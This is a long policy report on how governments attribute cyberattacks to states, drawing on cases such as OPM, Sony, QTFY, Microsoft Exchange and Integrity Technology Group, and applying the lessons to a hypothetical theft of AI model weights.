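The theft from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) shows why a government may keep quiet even about a very damaging operation. According to NDTV's *US Unlikely to Blame China Publicly Over OPM Data Breach*, hackers took basic job records of 4.2 million people and, in a second breach, security clearance data on 21.5 million. American officials privately said that the forensic evidence left little doubt that China was responsible. In June 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in unscripted remarks. But in July the White House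 decided not to accuse China formally.

Officials anonymously explained the decision not to blame China publicly in SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, a Washington Post report. They feared that making the case in public would expose American spying capabilities, and thought the benefit was too small to justify that. They also regarded the theft as ordinary espionage. Michael Hayden, a former NSA and CIA director, said he would have done the same "in a heartbeat". One official asked whether China would start charging NSA staff if the United States charged Chinese intelligence officers over the theft.

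Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, argued on Lawfare that the United States also had more to lose than China from an exchange of harsh sanctions. Zachary Goldman, a former Treasury official, pointed out in The Daily Beast's *Team Obama Knows China Is Behind the OPM Hack* that Washington had worked hard to build a norm against commercial cyber espionage. Punishing ordinary spying the same way could have blurred the distinction between the two.

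The critics had good arguments too. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, said the restraint signaled to foreign spies that they could steal far more online than they ever could in the Cold War, with fewer consequences. emptywheel's *The Bullshit Excuses for Not Retaliating for OPM* (2015) disputed the argument about sources, because the government had blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures without publishing its proof and could have done the same to China. This objection is strong, especially as the press had already reported that officials suspected Beijing. It is more likely that officials stayed silent because they feared Chinese retaliation and found it awkward to condemn something America also does.

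Officials considered imposing sanctions without publicly mentioning OPM, then telling Beijing privately that the theft was part of the reason. The CIA also withdrew officers from the American embassy in Beijing, according to a Washington Post story summarised in DW's *CIA withdraws officers from Beijing* (2015).

The same reasoning would apply to stolen weights if an intelligence service took them for its own use. It would be much weaker if the service gave them to a Chinese company, because the United States claims not to steal for its own companies.

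### Whether accusations change behaviour

Few American experts think that naming a state is enough to make its leaders give up a useful kind of spying. James Lewis, a cyber policy expert, says in OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work* (2024) that this is because the accused state knows "you're not going to do anything". Accusations may still make individual hackers less willing to work for a government, or force their employers to replace tools and investigate leaks.

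*Named but Hardly Shamed* (2020), a Columbia University study that Egloff and Smeets cite, examined what happened to nine hacking groups after someone exposed them. It found that exposure "unequivocally failed" to deter similar operations later. But the groups paused, which suggests that exposure disrupted them temporarily. Nine groups are a small sample, and a group that seems to have paused may only have become harder to detect.

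Larger studies have counted accusations rather than measured their effects. For her Stanford thesis *Strategic Publicity?* (2021), June Lee compiled the US government's public attributions to other states from 2010 to 2020. The attributions came through four channels: technical, criminal, official policy and unofficial policy. Relations with the accused state, domestic politics and earlier accusations by companies had no systematic effect on their timing. Foreign ministries may therefore be wrong to read a message into the date of an American indictment.

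*Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* draws on data for 2000 to 2023 and on Iran's 2022 cyberattack on Albania to argue that repeated accusations can build a shared practice of condemning certain behaviour. That may matter in the long run, but condemning attacks more often does not necessarily reduce them.

### The Obama-Xi agreement

The best evidence that pressure works comes from China. In May 2014 the United States charged the five officers from the APT1 unit with commercial espionage, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage.

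The security company FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for its interests. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) describes a fall of over 90%, from more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Private security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

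The agreement can't explain most of the fall, because the decline began before it, in mid-2014. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) also counted successful intrusions into all kinds of organisations, in the United States and 25 other countries, so the total doesn't measure commercial theft. FireEye could see only what its customers and investigations revealed, so the count would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

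MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some Obama officials saw the drop in attacks as proof that their approach had worked. The timing fits the 2014 charges, but also changes within China, where Xi was bringing military hacking under central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain. Attacks fell across 26 countries, as one would expect from a reorganisation, although hackers who feared exposure might also have cut back everywhere.

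Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, combined the two explanations. He suggested that Xi learned from American accusations what his own officers were doing without permission, which helped him stop it. On this view, the accusations were useful more as information than as a threat. Goldsmith had been sceptical of the agreement, so his acceptance that intrusions had fallen carries some weight, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can confirm his explanation of why they fell.

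The improvement did not last. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that the volume of Chinese cyber espionage had dropped "dramatically" after the agreement, but that China's hacking had since gone well beyond what it allowed. In the Carnegie study, Jon Bateman reports that some American analysts think China was never adequately deterred, while others blame the wider breakdown in relations. China says it has kept to the agreement and that the United States has stretched its meaning.

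American pressure probably contributed to a temporary fall in cyber theft. The accusations came with criminal charges, threatened sanctions and a summit that both presidents wanted to succeed, so we can't tell from this episode what an accusation would have achieved alone.

### China's denials and its own accusations

On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized web domains belonging to two hacking platforms, which they attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY. The next day Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the American statement lacked evidence and served a political agenda, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. He also called the United States the world's largest "hacking empire".

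The complaint about evidence deserves an answer, particularly when the accuser has published little. The complaints about political motive and hypocrisy don't bear on who carried out the operation, since a politically convenient accusation can be true and a country that hacks others can also be a victim. But hypocrisy weakens an accuser's claim that someone has broken a rule.

A denial is almost no evidence of innocence, because guilty and innocent governments both issue one. Lu Chuanying, who wrote the Carnegie study's chapter on Chinese views, accepts that a government will probably not admit its intelligence service's involvement, even when the evidence is compelling. An accusation can still succeed without an admission, because some governments, Lu adds, deny an operation and then quietly stop it.

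Lu's other objections are harder to dismiss. American companies hold much of the relevant data, so China can't check many of the accusations it faces. It also struggles to tell whether an accusation is meant to set a rule, prepare for sanctions or please voters. Bateman replies that he found no public attribution by the US government that later proved wrong. That is reassuring, although few attributions are ever tested.

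The American and Chinese researchers proposed a period of private consultation. The victim's government would present its complaint, the suspected state would investigate and report back, and the victim could go public if nothing improved by a deadline. In a case of stolen weights, the delay could give a guilty government time to destroy evidence, so investigators would need to secure the foreign servers' records before the consultation began. The researchers admit that Washington is unlikely to accept the plan without credible assurances that China would act on its complaints.

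China now makes its own accusations. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security announced it had "solid evidence" that the NSA had infiltrated the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. Lin later said the United States had never responded to the charge.

China's claim is plausible, since the NSA has the skill to do this and American officials openly defend spying on foreign governments. But the ministry making the claim runs its own hackers, and its assertion of "solid evidence" deserves no more trust than an American agency's assertion of "high confidence". To verify the claim, outsiders would need to see the indicators and find the same traces independently. Resemblance to known NSA tools would not be enough, because hackers leaked many of those tools in 2016 and 2017 and anyone could have copied them. China also alleges that the NSA was preparing to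 disrupt the centre, and proving that would require evidence of more than access.

Bateman argues that leaks, whistleblowers and rival companies' reports discourage American officials from inventing attributions. Those checks are weaker in China, so the ministry's claim warrants extra caution, though it may still be true.

China would probably reply similarly to an American accusation over stolen weights. An unnamed security expert told the Global Times that NightEagle, a group he traced to the United States, has been stealing from Chinese technology companies, including developers of large AI models. Washington could answer that it spies for national security and not to help American companies. To use that distinction against China, it would have to show that the stolen weights went to a Chinese company.

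## Publishing evidence without exposing its sources

A government that decides to accuse another state publicly has to choose how much evidence to release. The best evidence often comes from a source that works only as long as the accused state doesn't know about it.

### What disclosure costs

If an intelligence service publishes a file that only an implant (software it hid in the target's network) could have copied, the target will remove the implant and search for similar ones elsewhere, so one disclosure can end several operations. If the evidence identifies an informant, that person may go to prison or be killed. If officials quote an intercepted message, the people who sent it will stop using that channel or change its encryption.

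Officials can expose a source without naming it. In April 1986 Ronald Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its mission in East Berlin, sent before and after a bomb killed American soldiers at a Berlin nightclub. He dated some of the messages, and anyone in Tripoli who had handled them could work out that the Americans were reading them. The risk is greatest when few people knew the published fact. If only four officials knew when a ministry ordered a theft, publishing the date leaves the ministry with four suspects.

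A source may be lost even if nothing is published, so the relevant risk is only what publication adds. If an intercepted channel has a 20% chance of closing soon anyway, and publication would raise that to 70%, the expected loss from publishing is half the channel's value. The expected loss is almost zero if the government is about to arrest the operators or seize their servers, because that would alert them anyway.

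Officials weigh the possible loss of a source against how many people the evidence would convince and whether those people would then act differently. An ally whose own spies have reached the same conclusion doesn't need to see the intercept, but a parliament undecided about sanctions might. The agency that runs the source knows its value best but has a reason to exaggerate it, so someone outside the agency should question the estimate.

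Withholding evidence can also do harm by leaving an attribution in doubt. Tran's *The Law of Attribution* gives the example of the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American election. The published report was 25 pages long but contained little of the evidence that Russia had carried out the hacking. People across the political spectrum questioned the claim, and a Kremlin spokesman had already told the United States to stop talking about it or "produce some proof at last". Tran thinks much of the evidence probably came from covert operations that the agencies could not reveal, but argues that the continuing doubt delayed discussion of how to respond.

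### Ways of releasing a case

Eichensehr lists four forms of public attribution by the United States: indictments, sanctions, technical alerts and official statements. Governments can also persuade people privately or let outsiders examine the evidence. These methods differ in what outsiders can check.

| Method | What an outsider can check | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions only | Whether the claim fits known facts and the agency's past record | Very little |
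| Open or commercial evidence | Most of the published case | The secret lead, if the discovery looks too lucky |
| Detailed indictment | Names, dates and companies that left traces elsewhere | Witnesses, or the access behind an unusual detail |
| Technical advisory | Whether the same indicators appear in the reader's own network | Which traces defenders can recognise |
| Closed briefing | The intelligence itself, but only for those invited | The source, to everyone in the room |
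| Outside review | The reviewers' independence and reasoning | The source, to the reviewers |

Publishing conclusions without the evidence behind them works best when events will soon test them. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) discusses how the United States and Britain published intelligence about Russia's plans before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Outsiders could compare the warnings with commercial satellite pictures of Russian troops, and the invasion then proved the warnings right. An accusation of theft usually gets no such confirmation.

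To prove a claim without revealing its secret source, investigators can use the secret intelligence as a lead and look for the same facts in evidence they can publish. If an intercept identifies a server, for example, a security company may have records of the server's traffic. But investigators who already know the answer may notice only what supports it. It is safer to give the publishable evidence to a second team that has not seen the intercept and see whether that team reaches the same conclusion.

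Companies can publish supporting evidence themselves. When the United States exposed the hacking group QTFY in August 2026, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, released its own description of the group's methods, as ABC Audio's *FBI says Chinese hacking group targeted US government agencies for years* (2026) mentions. Other companies could compare that description with their own records. The lab had helped the government disrupt the group, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, so its description was not fully independent confirmation.

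A detailed indictment can include much that an official statement leaves out. In July 2018 American prosecutors charged 12 GRU officers over the theft of the Democrats' files. The indictment named the officers' units and listed phrases that they had allegedly looked up online hours before the same phrases appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post. Readers could compare the phrases with the post, but could not see the search records. The list also gave the GRU reason to ask how the Americans knew about the searches. Prosecutors can limit what they reveal, because an indictment doesn't have to contain all their evidence.

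Technical advisories are the easiest to test. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) came with two downloadable files of indicators that any company could search for in its logs. (The CNMF is a unit of the US military's Cyber Command.) Some of the evidence was safe to publish because the hackers had left it in the open, including parts of a program for managing hijacked devices. CISA (2025), the US civilian cyber security agency, noted in an advisory on Chinese hackers that the activity overlapped with companies' reports on a group called Salt Typhoon, so readers could compare the advisory with those reports.

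Like earlier advisories, the QTFY advisory offers less evidence about the sponsor than about the operator. It states that Chinese government personnel in four places used the group's relay network, which hides where traffic comes from. It bases this on identifying strings sent by software at Chinese network addresses. Outsiders can search for these strings but can't tell from them who was using the software.

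In a closed briefing, allies or legislators can question the analysts and see the intelligence itself, but the public learns only whether they were convinced. Briefings also depend on people making the effort to examine the evidence. Members of Congress could read the full October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which included dissenting views, but by most accounts few did before voting to authorise war.

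Outside reviewers can examine secret evidence and publish their conclusions, as two research firms did with OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face intrusion. Companies and think tanks have proposed a permanent international body to do this. Eichensehr would have it work alongside the governments, companies and universities that already make attributions, not replace them, because a variety of investigators makes useful attributions more likely. Governments would probably be much more willing to show it logs and malware than an informant's reports.

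### Sony Pictures

On 24 November 2014, staff at the film studio Sony Pictures found threats on their computer screens. Hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace had wiped thousands of machines, and they later published unreleased films, salaries and private emails. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un.

On 19 December, the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It said the malware shared code, encryption methods and ways of deleting data with earlier North Korean malware. It also said that IP addresses linked to North Korea had communicated with IP addresses written into the malware, and that the tools resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The statement included neither the code nor the addresses. The FBI said it could not share everything because it had to protect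 "sensitive sources and methods".

Several specialists, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, were unconvinced. Marc Rogers, a security researcher, pointed out that other hackers could have reused the code and the servers. The hackers' first message to Sony's executives had demanded money without mentioning the film, which seemed odd if the film was their motive. Norse, a security company, blamed a small group that included a former Sony employee.

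The government imposed sanctions on North Korea on 2 January 2015, while some people still doubted its attribution. Eichensehr notes that the Treasury's announcement cited the attack on Sony. Five days later the FBI's director, James Comey, said the hackers had sometimes forgotten to disguise their connections, revealing internet addresses that only North Koreans used. This was much better evidence, but outsiders still couldn't check it.

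On 18 January the New York Times reported that the NSA had been breaking into North Korean networks since 2010, and that evidence from this access had helped persuade Barack Obama to accuse North Korea. The report relied on former officials and a leaked NSA document. If the report was right, secrecy worked out badly for the government, because it withheld the source when the evidence would have been most persuasive and the source became public anyway.

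In September 2018 the Justice Department unsealed a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. An FBI agent's 179-page affidavit linked the email and social media accounts behind the attack to accounts that Park used while working for a North Korean front company. Investigators had obtained about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 accounts. The hackers had also sent malicious emails to a cinema chain and to a British company making a drama about a scientist held prisoner in North Korea. Those targets suggest that the hackers were motivated from the start by films and television about the country. Park has never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

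The sceptics were right in December 2014 that the published case was weak, because readers could not measure how close the similarities were or rule out an impostor. Someone who had seen only the FBI's statement could reasonably have thought North Korea was the most likely culprit while remaining far from certain. The sceptics should also have given some weight to the evidence the FBI said it was withholding, but not full credit, because American agencies had also been confident, wrongly, about Iraq's weapons.

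Norse's case against a former employee was much weaker. The company never published proof, and gaps in the case against North Korea were not evidence that the employee was responsible. Doubts about North Korea's role that were reasonable in December became harder to defend after Comey's remarks, and much harder after the complaint.

The complaint also shows that prosecutors could make a strong case largely from search warrants and victims' computers, without revealing the NSA's access. However, it came more than three and a half years after the sanctions. Proving a case again with evidence that can be published can protect a source, but that evidence may come too late to win support for the response.

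### The QTFY correction

On 26 August 2026 American officials released three documents about QTFY: a press release, an FBI agent's affidavit supporting the seizure of the group's web domains, and the technical advisory. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) named seven federal bodies "among the victims" of the group's intrusions, but the affidavit described all seven as targets and only some as victims of a break-in.

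| Body named in the press release | What the affidavit and advisory support |
|---|---|
| NASA | An attempt in 2019 failed because NASA had already fixed the flaw |
| Senate | The group scanned its network in March 2026 but failed to get in |
| Federal Reserve | The group used an exploit against it in 2019, with no result given |
| Justice Department | The same |
| Energy Department | Intrusions at three of its laboratories in September 2024 |
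| Department of Health and Human Services | An intrusion at one of its agencies in September 2024 |
| National Institutes of Health | An intrusion in September 2024 |

The documents therefore support describing three of the seven as victims. Two others kept the hackers out, and the advisory is unclear about what happened at the remaining two.

The error spread quickly. ITPro's *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA* reported that the group had breached the Senate as well as the agencies in its headline. CyberScoop quoted the affidavit but still listed NASA and the Federal Reserve among the networks the group had entered. Other reports were more careful. ABC Audio noted that the court documents did not suggest a successful hack of NASA. *Chinese-backed hackers targeted NASA, Fed, Justice Department, Senate* (Avcioglu, 2026) used the word "targeted" and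 reported that the attack on NASA had failed.

On 28 August the department changed "victims" to "targets" and added a note that the edits were meant to make the release match the affidavit. According to *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026), the department explained that the release had "described all agencies as victims", although the affidavit made clear that "only some were compromised". The correction did not list the compromised agencies, and Reuters could not immediately establish which they were, according to an early version of its story in The Jerusalem Post, *US officials claim government agencies were targeted, not hacked by China*.

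Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*, points out that state hackers target federal agencies almost routinely, while a breach has consequences for the people whose data is inside. Confusing targets with victims did not affect the attribution, because the evidence linking the operation to QTFY and its Chinese employer was the same after the correction. But China's embassy in Washington had already accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear or discredit China", as Vicens and Satter report, and the mistake gave China a real error to cite. The exaggeration was also unnecessary, since the advisory says that in May 2024 the group stole data from more than 300 organisations around the world, including American defence contractors.

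Every sentence in a public accusation must match the sworn document it is based on. Agents have a strong reason to choose their verbs carefully in an affidavit, because knowingly lying in one is a crime. A press officer who replaces "targeted" with a stronger verb can make a failed attempt sound like a theft.

A drafter can write the number of the supporting affidavit paragraph beside each sentence of the release, and cut any sentence that has no number. The agent who swore the affidavit should then read the final version, including the headline and the quotations from ministers. The whole team should use fixed meanings for "scanned", "attempted", "entered" and "copied". These steps won't catch mistakes in the affidavit, but they keep new ones out of the release.

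### Certainty and public support

Governments publish evidence partly to win support for a response, and several survey experiments have tested how certainty affects that support. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) gave Americans short descriptions of an attack on their country. They varied whether the attack was cyber or physical, how much damage it did, how certain the government was about who was responsible, and when it found out.

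Support for retaliation fell when the attacker's identity was uncertain or discovery took a long time, for both physical and cyber attacks. These conditions affected support more than any other factor tested. The amount of damage had no detectable effect, because support was high even for small attacks. This result is less settled, since earlier experiments found more support for retaliation when a cyberattack killed people.

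For *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios that varied the suspect, the certainty of attribution, the proposed response and the risk of escalation. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), one attack was attributed to China with 70% certainty and another to Britain with 40% certainty. Lower certainty reduced support for retaliation, but the effect depended on the suspect and on the respondent's political party. A government may therefore find it easy to win support for punishing a familiar rival on weak evidence, so officials have reason to set their own standard of proof and not rely on public opinion to restrain them.

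In the survey experiments in *Denying the Obvious*, a denial reduced support for escalation even when everyone could see who was responsible, although an earlier study found no such effect. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) argue that retaliation is more likely but less severe when the attacker can deny responsibility. They distinguish deniability from uncertainty, since a victim can be sure who attacked it while the attacker still denies it, so this claim does not necessarily contradict their earlier finding.

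These results show that people respond to certainty, but they leave open whether publishing evidence creates it. Respondents in the 2024 experiment read a percentage and had no reason to doubt it. Governments rarely give one, and many people would not believe it if they did. A better test of published evidence would show different groups the same accusation with different levels of support, such as a bare conclusion, a summary of the logs or an independent expert's report. Even that would measure reactions to an imagined attack. After the real SolarWinds hack, the same two researchers reported in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* that the American public was sceptical of retaliation, despite calls for it from both parties.

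### Evidence about stolen weights

After a theft of model weights, both the government and the laboratory have secrets to protect. The laboratory's logs show what it monitors and how long it keeps records. If it publishes the times of the theft and the first alert, other intruders learn how long they would have before anyone reacted. The laboratory should therefore fix the weaknesses its evidence reveals before it releases anything.

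Proof can also reveal the model's design. Suppose the government announces that the thief sent 3 terabytes, the full size of the weight files. If the model stores each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, a rival can work out that it has about 3 × 10¹² / 2 = 1.5 trillion parameters. Saying "several terabytes" would support the accusation almost as well. A provenance test that compares weights reveals even more if outsiders need both models to repeat it. Independent reviewers could instead run the test on the laboratory's premises and publish only the method, the threshold and the p-value.

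Planted fingerprints are easier to reveal in stages. Before any theft, the laboratory can add a long random string to each secret question and answer, hash each result separately, and deposit the hashes with a court or an auditor. If a suspect model appears, the laboratory reveals one question, its answer and its random string. Anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the laboratory chose the pair before the theft, then put the question to the model. The other questions stay secret for later tests. Independent witnesses should ask the question and record the reply before the question becomes public, because the thief could then block it.

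If the claim that a foreign government ordered the theft depends on an informant in a foreign ministry, officials can publish the laboratory's evidence about the operator and show the informant's report only to people who need to see it. Officials should then say publicly that the published evidence identifies the operator, but that the claim about who ordered the theft relies on intelligence they are withholding. This will attract criticism, but readers will know which part of the accusation they are taking on trust.

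## Joint attribution by allies and the delay before a response

Once a government knows what evidence it can publish, it can accuse the other state on its own or wait for allies to join. An accusation from several governments is harder to dismiss, and the accused state can't easily retaliate against all of them. But allies need time to examine the case, and a stolen AI model may lose much of its value while they do.

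Rupp and Paulus identified three ways states coordinate. Governments can make an accusation together, support another state's accusation with or without an assessment of their own, or endorse it later. In recent years, the four countries in their study mostly made accusations together, through joint statements or advisories.

### How allies agree on a text

One state usually leads a joint attribution because it has most of the evidence, and that state is often the United States. Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations*, studied public attributions up to March 2020 and found that the American government and American companies made more of them than anyone else. Coordinated attributions were more common among countries with close alliances and intelligence-sharing agreements. The data came from an English-language source,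 which probably missed accusations in other languages. Allies tend to have the same enemies, so the correlation doesn't prove that sharing intelligence leads them to accuse together.

The lead state can share indicators of compromise widely, because they reveal relatively little and partners can search for them in their own networks. It normally sends its written assessment to fewer governments. Intercepts and informants' reports go to the fewest, often only the other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The lead state circulates a draft and asks each partner which parts it can accept.

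A partner's analysts search for the indicators and compare the assessment with what their own spies know. Its lawyers check whether the draft accuses the other state of breaking international law, and its ministers decide whether to sign.

An ally adds evidence when it finds the same intruder in its own networks. Suppose the lead state's evidence puts the odds that a ministry was responsible at 9 to 1, or 90%. An ally's independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 36 to 1, or 97%. Ten allies who have only read the lead state's file add no evidence, so the odds stay at 9 to 1, although one of them may notice a mistake.

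Each government signs only what it is willing to defend, so their statements differ in strength. In February 2018 several governments issued statements about NotPetya, malware that had spread from Ukraine the previous June and damaged companies around the world. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. Canada's signals intelligence agency said only that actors in Russia had developed the malware, which could also describe private criminals.

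Agreement is hardest for the European Union. Each member state decides whom it blames, and a declaration on behalf of the EU normally needs the consent of all 27. If each government were 97% likely to accept a strong text, and they decided independently, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.97²⁷, or about 44%. In practice, governments negotiate and often weaken the text until none of them objects.

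Allies can reach agreement by citing another government's judgement. When the United States formally blamed Russia for SolarWinds in April 2021, the EU expressed solidarity over an operation that "the United States assesses" Russia had carried out. Every member state could accept that this was the American view, whatever it thought of the evidence.

Statements that require unanimity can still be strongly worded. In May 2022 the EU directly blamed Russia for an attack on the American satellite company Viasat that disabled its modems in Ukraine about an hour before the Russian invasion. The attack also cut off remote access to thousands of German wind turbines, so the EU had victims of its own. Its members were already imposing heavy sanctions on Russia over the war, so they had little left to lose by accusing it.

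### Three statements on Microsoft Exchange

In early 2021 hackers used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, widely used email server software, to break into tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft published fixes on 2 March and blamed a group it called Hafnium, which it described as state-sponsored and based in China. On 19 July the United States, the EU and NATO all issued statements.

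- The United States attributed the espionage "with a high degree of confidence" to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security.
- The EU assessed that the hacking had come "from the territory of China" and urged the Chinese authorities to act against it.
- NATO acknowledged that allies such as Canada, Britain and the United States had blamed China, and called on all states, including China, to behave responsibly in cyberspace.

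Only the American statement connects the hackers to a government body, and its phrase "affiliated with" doesn't mean that the ministry ordered the intrusions. The EU's wording would fit a complaint about due diligence. NATO recorded an accusation by some of its members but did not adopt it.

The EU's weaker wording is poor evidence that European analysts doubted the American conclusion. Its members negotiated in private, so outsiders can't tell who wanted the phrase about territory. Hungary had blocked EU criticism of China over Hong Kong that spring and might have vetoed a stronger text. Some members may also have seen less of the intelligence.

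### How long seven cases took

In the table, a penalty means sanctions or criminal charges, not the seizure of servers or domains. Both day counts start from the date in the second column.

| Case | Count starts | Joint accusation | Days | First penalty | Days | States taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017, the attack | 15 February 2018 | 233 | 15 March 2018, US sanctions | 261 | Five Eyes, Denmark and others |
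| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020, public disclosure | 15 April 2021 | 123 | 15 April 2021, US sanctions | 123 | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia; solidarity from the EU and NATO |
| Microsoft Exchange | 2 March 2021, public disclosure | 19 July 2021 | 139 | 8 July 2025, US charges announced | 1,589 | Five Eyes and Japan; weaker texts from the EU and NATO |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022, the attack | 10 May 2022 | 75 | None announced with the accusation | – | EU, Five Eyes and others |
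| APT31 statements | 2021, British MPs' email targeted | 25 March 2024 (26 March in New Zealand) | Over 800 | 25 March 2024, US charges, US and British sanctions | Over 800 | United States, Britain, New Zealand |
| Salt Typhoon | 25 September 2024, first press report | 27 August 2025 | 336 | 17 January 2025, US sanctions | 114 | 13 countries, including the Five Eyes, Germany and Japan |
| Integrity Technology Group | April 2022, earliest scans with a known date | 8 October 2026 | About 1,640 | 3 January 2025, US sanctions | About 990 | Seven countries |

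The table can't rank governments by speed, because the starting dates aren't equivalent. Victims notice at once when an attack disables their computers, but may not discover espionage for years.

Every joint accusation in the table took at least 75 days, but governments that spoke alone were much faster. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia four days after NotPetya struck. American agencies called the SolarWinds hackers "likely Russian in origin" after 23 days, and the FBI blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony after 25.

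A government can also impose penalties before its allies join in attributing an attack. The United States sanctioned a company in Sichuan over the intrusions into American phone companies by Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, 222 days before the joint advisory. In the Exchange case, the joint accusation came first, after less than five months, and there were no public charges over the intrusions for four more years.

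The APT31 statements were closer to three separate accusations made at about the same time. TRT World reported that the United States charged seven alleged members of the group, which it said China's Ministry of State Security ran from Wuhan. Britain sanctioned two people and a company. New Zealand blamed a different group, APT40, for a break-in at the office that drafts its laws, and told its diplomats to raise the matter with the Chinese ambassador.

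Britain was also more certain about one operation than another. It judged that APT31 was "almost certainly" responsible for targeting MPs' email, but only "highly likely" that a Chinese state-affiliated actor it did not name had broken into the Electoral Commission. On Britain's probability yardstick, "almost certainly" means at least 95% and "highly likely" means about 80–90%.

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of using the Five Eyes to spread false information about Chinese hackers. Allied accusations deserve suspicion when they may all rely on the same American intelligence. But New Zealand had its own victim and blamed a different group, so it was not simply repeating the American accusation.

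### The Integrity Technology Group advisory

On 8 October 2026, ten agencies from seven countries published a 58-page advisory about hackers who work with Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese security company. The FBI, the NSA and CISA wrote it with agencies from Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Spain. According to News Wire's *New Zealand NCSC joins warning on China-linked Integrity Tech* (2026), the agencies said the company has links to the Chinese government and that its employees build or buy hacking tools, run servers and break into networks.

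The Justice Department and the FBI announced the same day that they had seized seven web domains. The Tribune's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains* reports that a judge in Pennsylvania had approved the warrant two days earlier so that the FBI could redirect the domains to its own servers. The domains supported Microscan, a tool that looked for weaknesses in networks, and FishHub, a tool that helped hackers break in through deceptive emails and then download more malware.

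Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the company used one of the seven domains to reach Microscan and that five others delivered FishHub's malware. The seventh maintained the hackers' access to two Taiwanese universities, which they had broken into soon after scanning them in August 2022 and March 2023. The Justice Department counts about 20 Taiwanese universities as confirmed victims of FishHub. Microscan had also scanned an American power company and airports in Japan and Poland, but the court filings did not establish that anyone had broken into any of them.

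The list of signatories doesn't match the list of targets. Hackers had scanned airports in Japan and Poland, but of the two only Japan signed. Taiwan didn't sign either. Australia signed, although the advisory did not list it among the victims' locations. In iTnews' *ASD joins seven-nation alert as US seizes Chinese hacking firm's tools*, an Australian official explained that the same techniques could work against Australian organisations.

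Germany also did not sign, though it had joined an April advisory on Chinese hackers' networks of hijacked devices (Bloomberg Government, *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices*, 2026). A missing signature is weak evidence that a government doubted the attribution, because it may not have had time to check the draft or may not have wanted a quarrel with China at the time. The United States had published its QTFY advisory in August without any foreign partners.

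The advisory's ten signatures do not represent ten independent findings. Its information came from several FBI investigations, and a partner could support the warning without doing its own investigation of the company.

The FBI also goes further than the joint text. *The FBI has seized tools used by Chinese hackers for cyber operations* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the FBI regards the company as the true identity of Flax Typhoon, security researchers' name for a hacking group. The ten agencies wrote only that the activity was consistent with Flax Typhoon and two other groups. *FBI seizes Integrity Tech tools amid Flax Typhoon advisory* (The Vanguard USA) notes that the agencies also cautioned that such names may not exactly match the American government's own attribution.

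The published evidence about the operator is good. In 2024 the US Department of Justice described an online application that let the company's customers control hijacked devices. The application prominently displayed one of the company's brand names.

The evidence about the sponsor is weaker. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Vulnerability Scanning and Spear Phishing Tools* (2026) states that the company has contracts with the Chinese government. The advisory says that some of the stolen email could be opened only from internet addresses in Xiamen. As with i-Soon, this evidence doesn't show that a ministry ordered a particular break-in. The Justice Department had announced no charges against the company or its staff when it seized the domains. China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as politically motivated misinformation.

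The Five Eyes countries had already blamed the company in September 2024 for a botnet, a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices, which the FBI disrupted. The United States sanctioned the company 107 days later. The company replied that the allegations had no factual basis. Britain sanctioned it and i-Soon in December 2025, according to ITPro's *US seizes vulnerability scanning and spear phishing tools used by China-sponsored hackers*.

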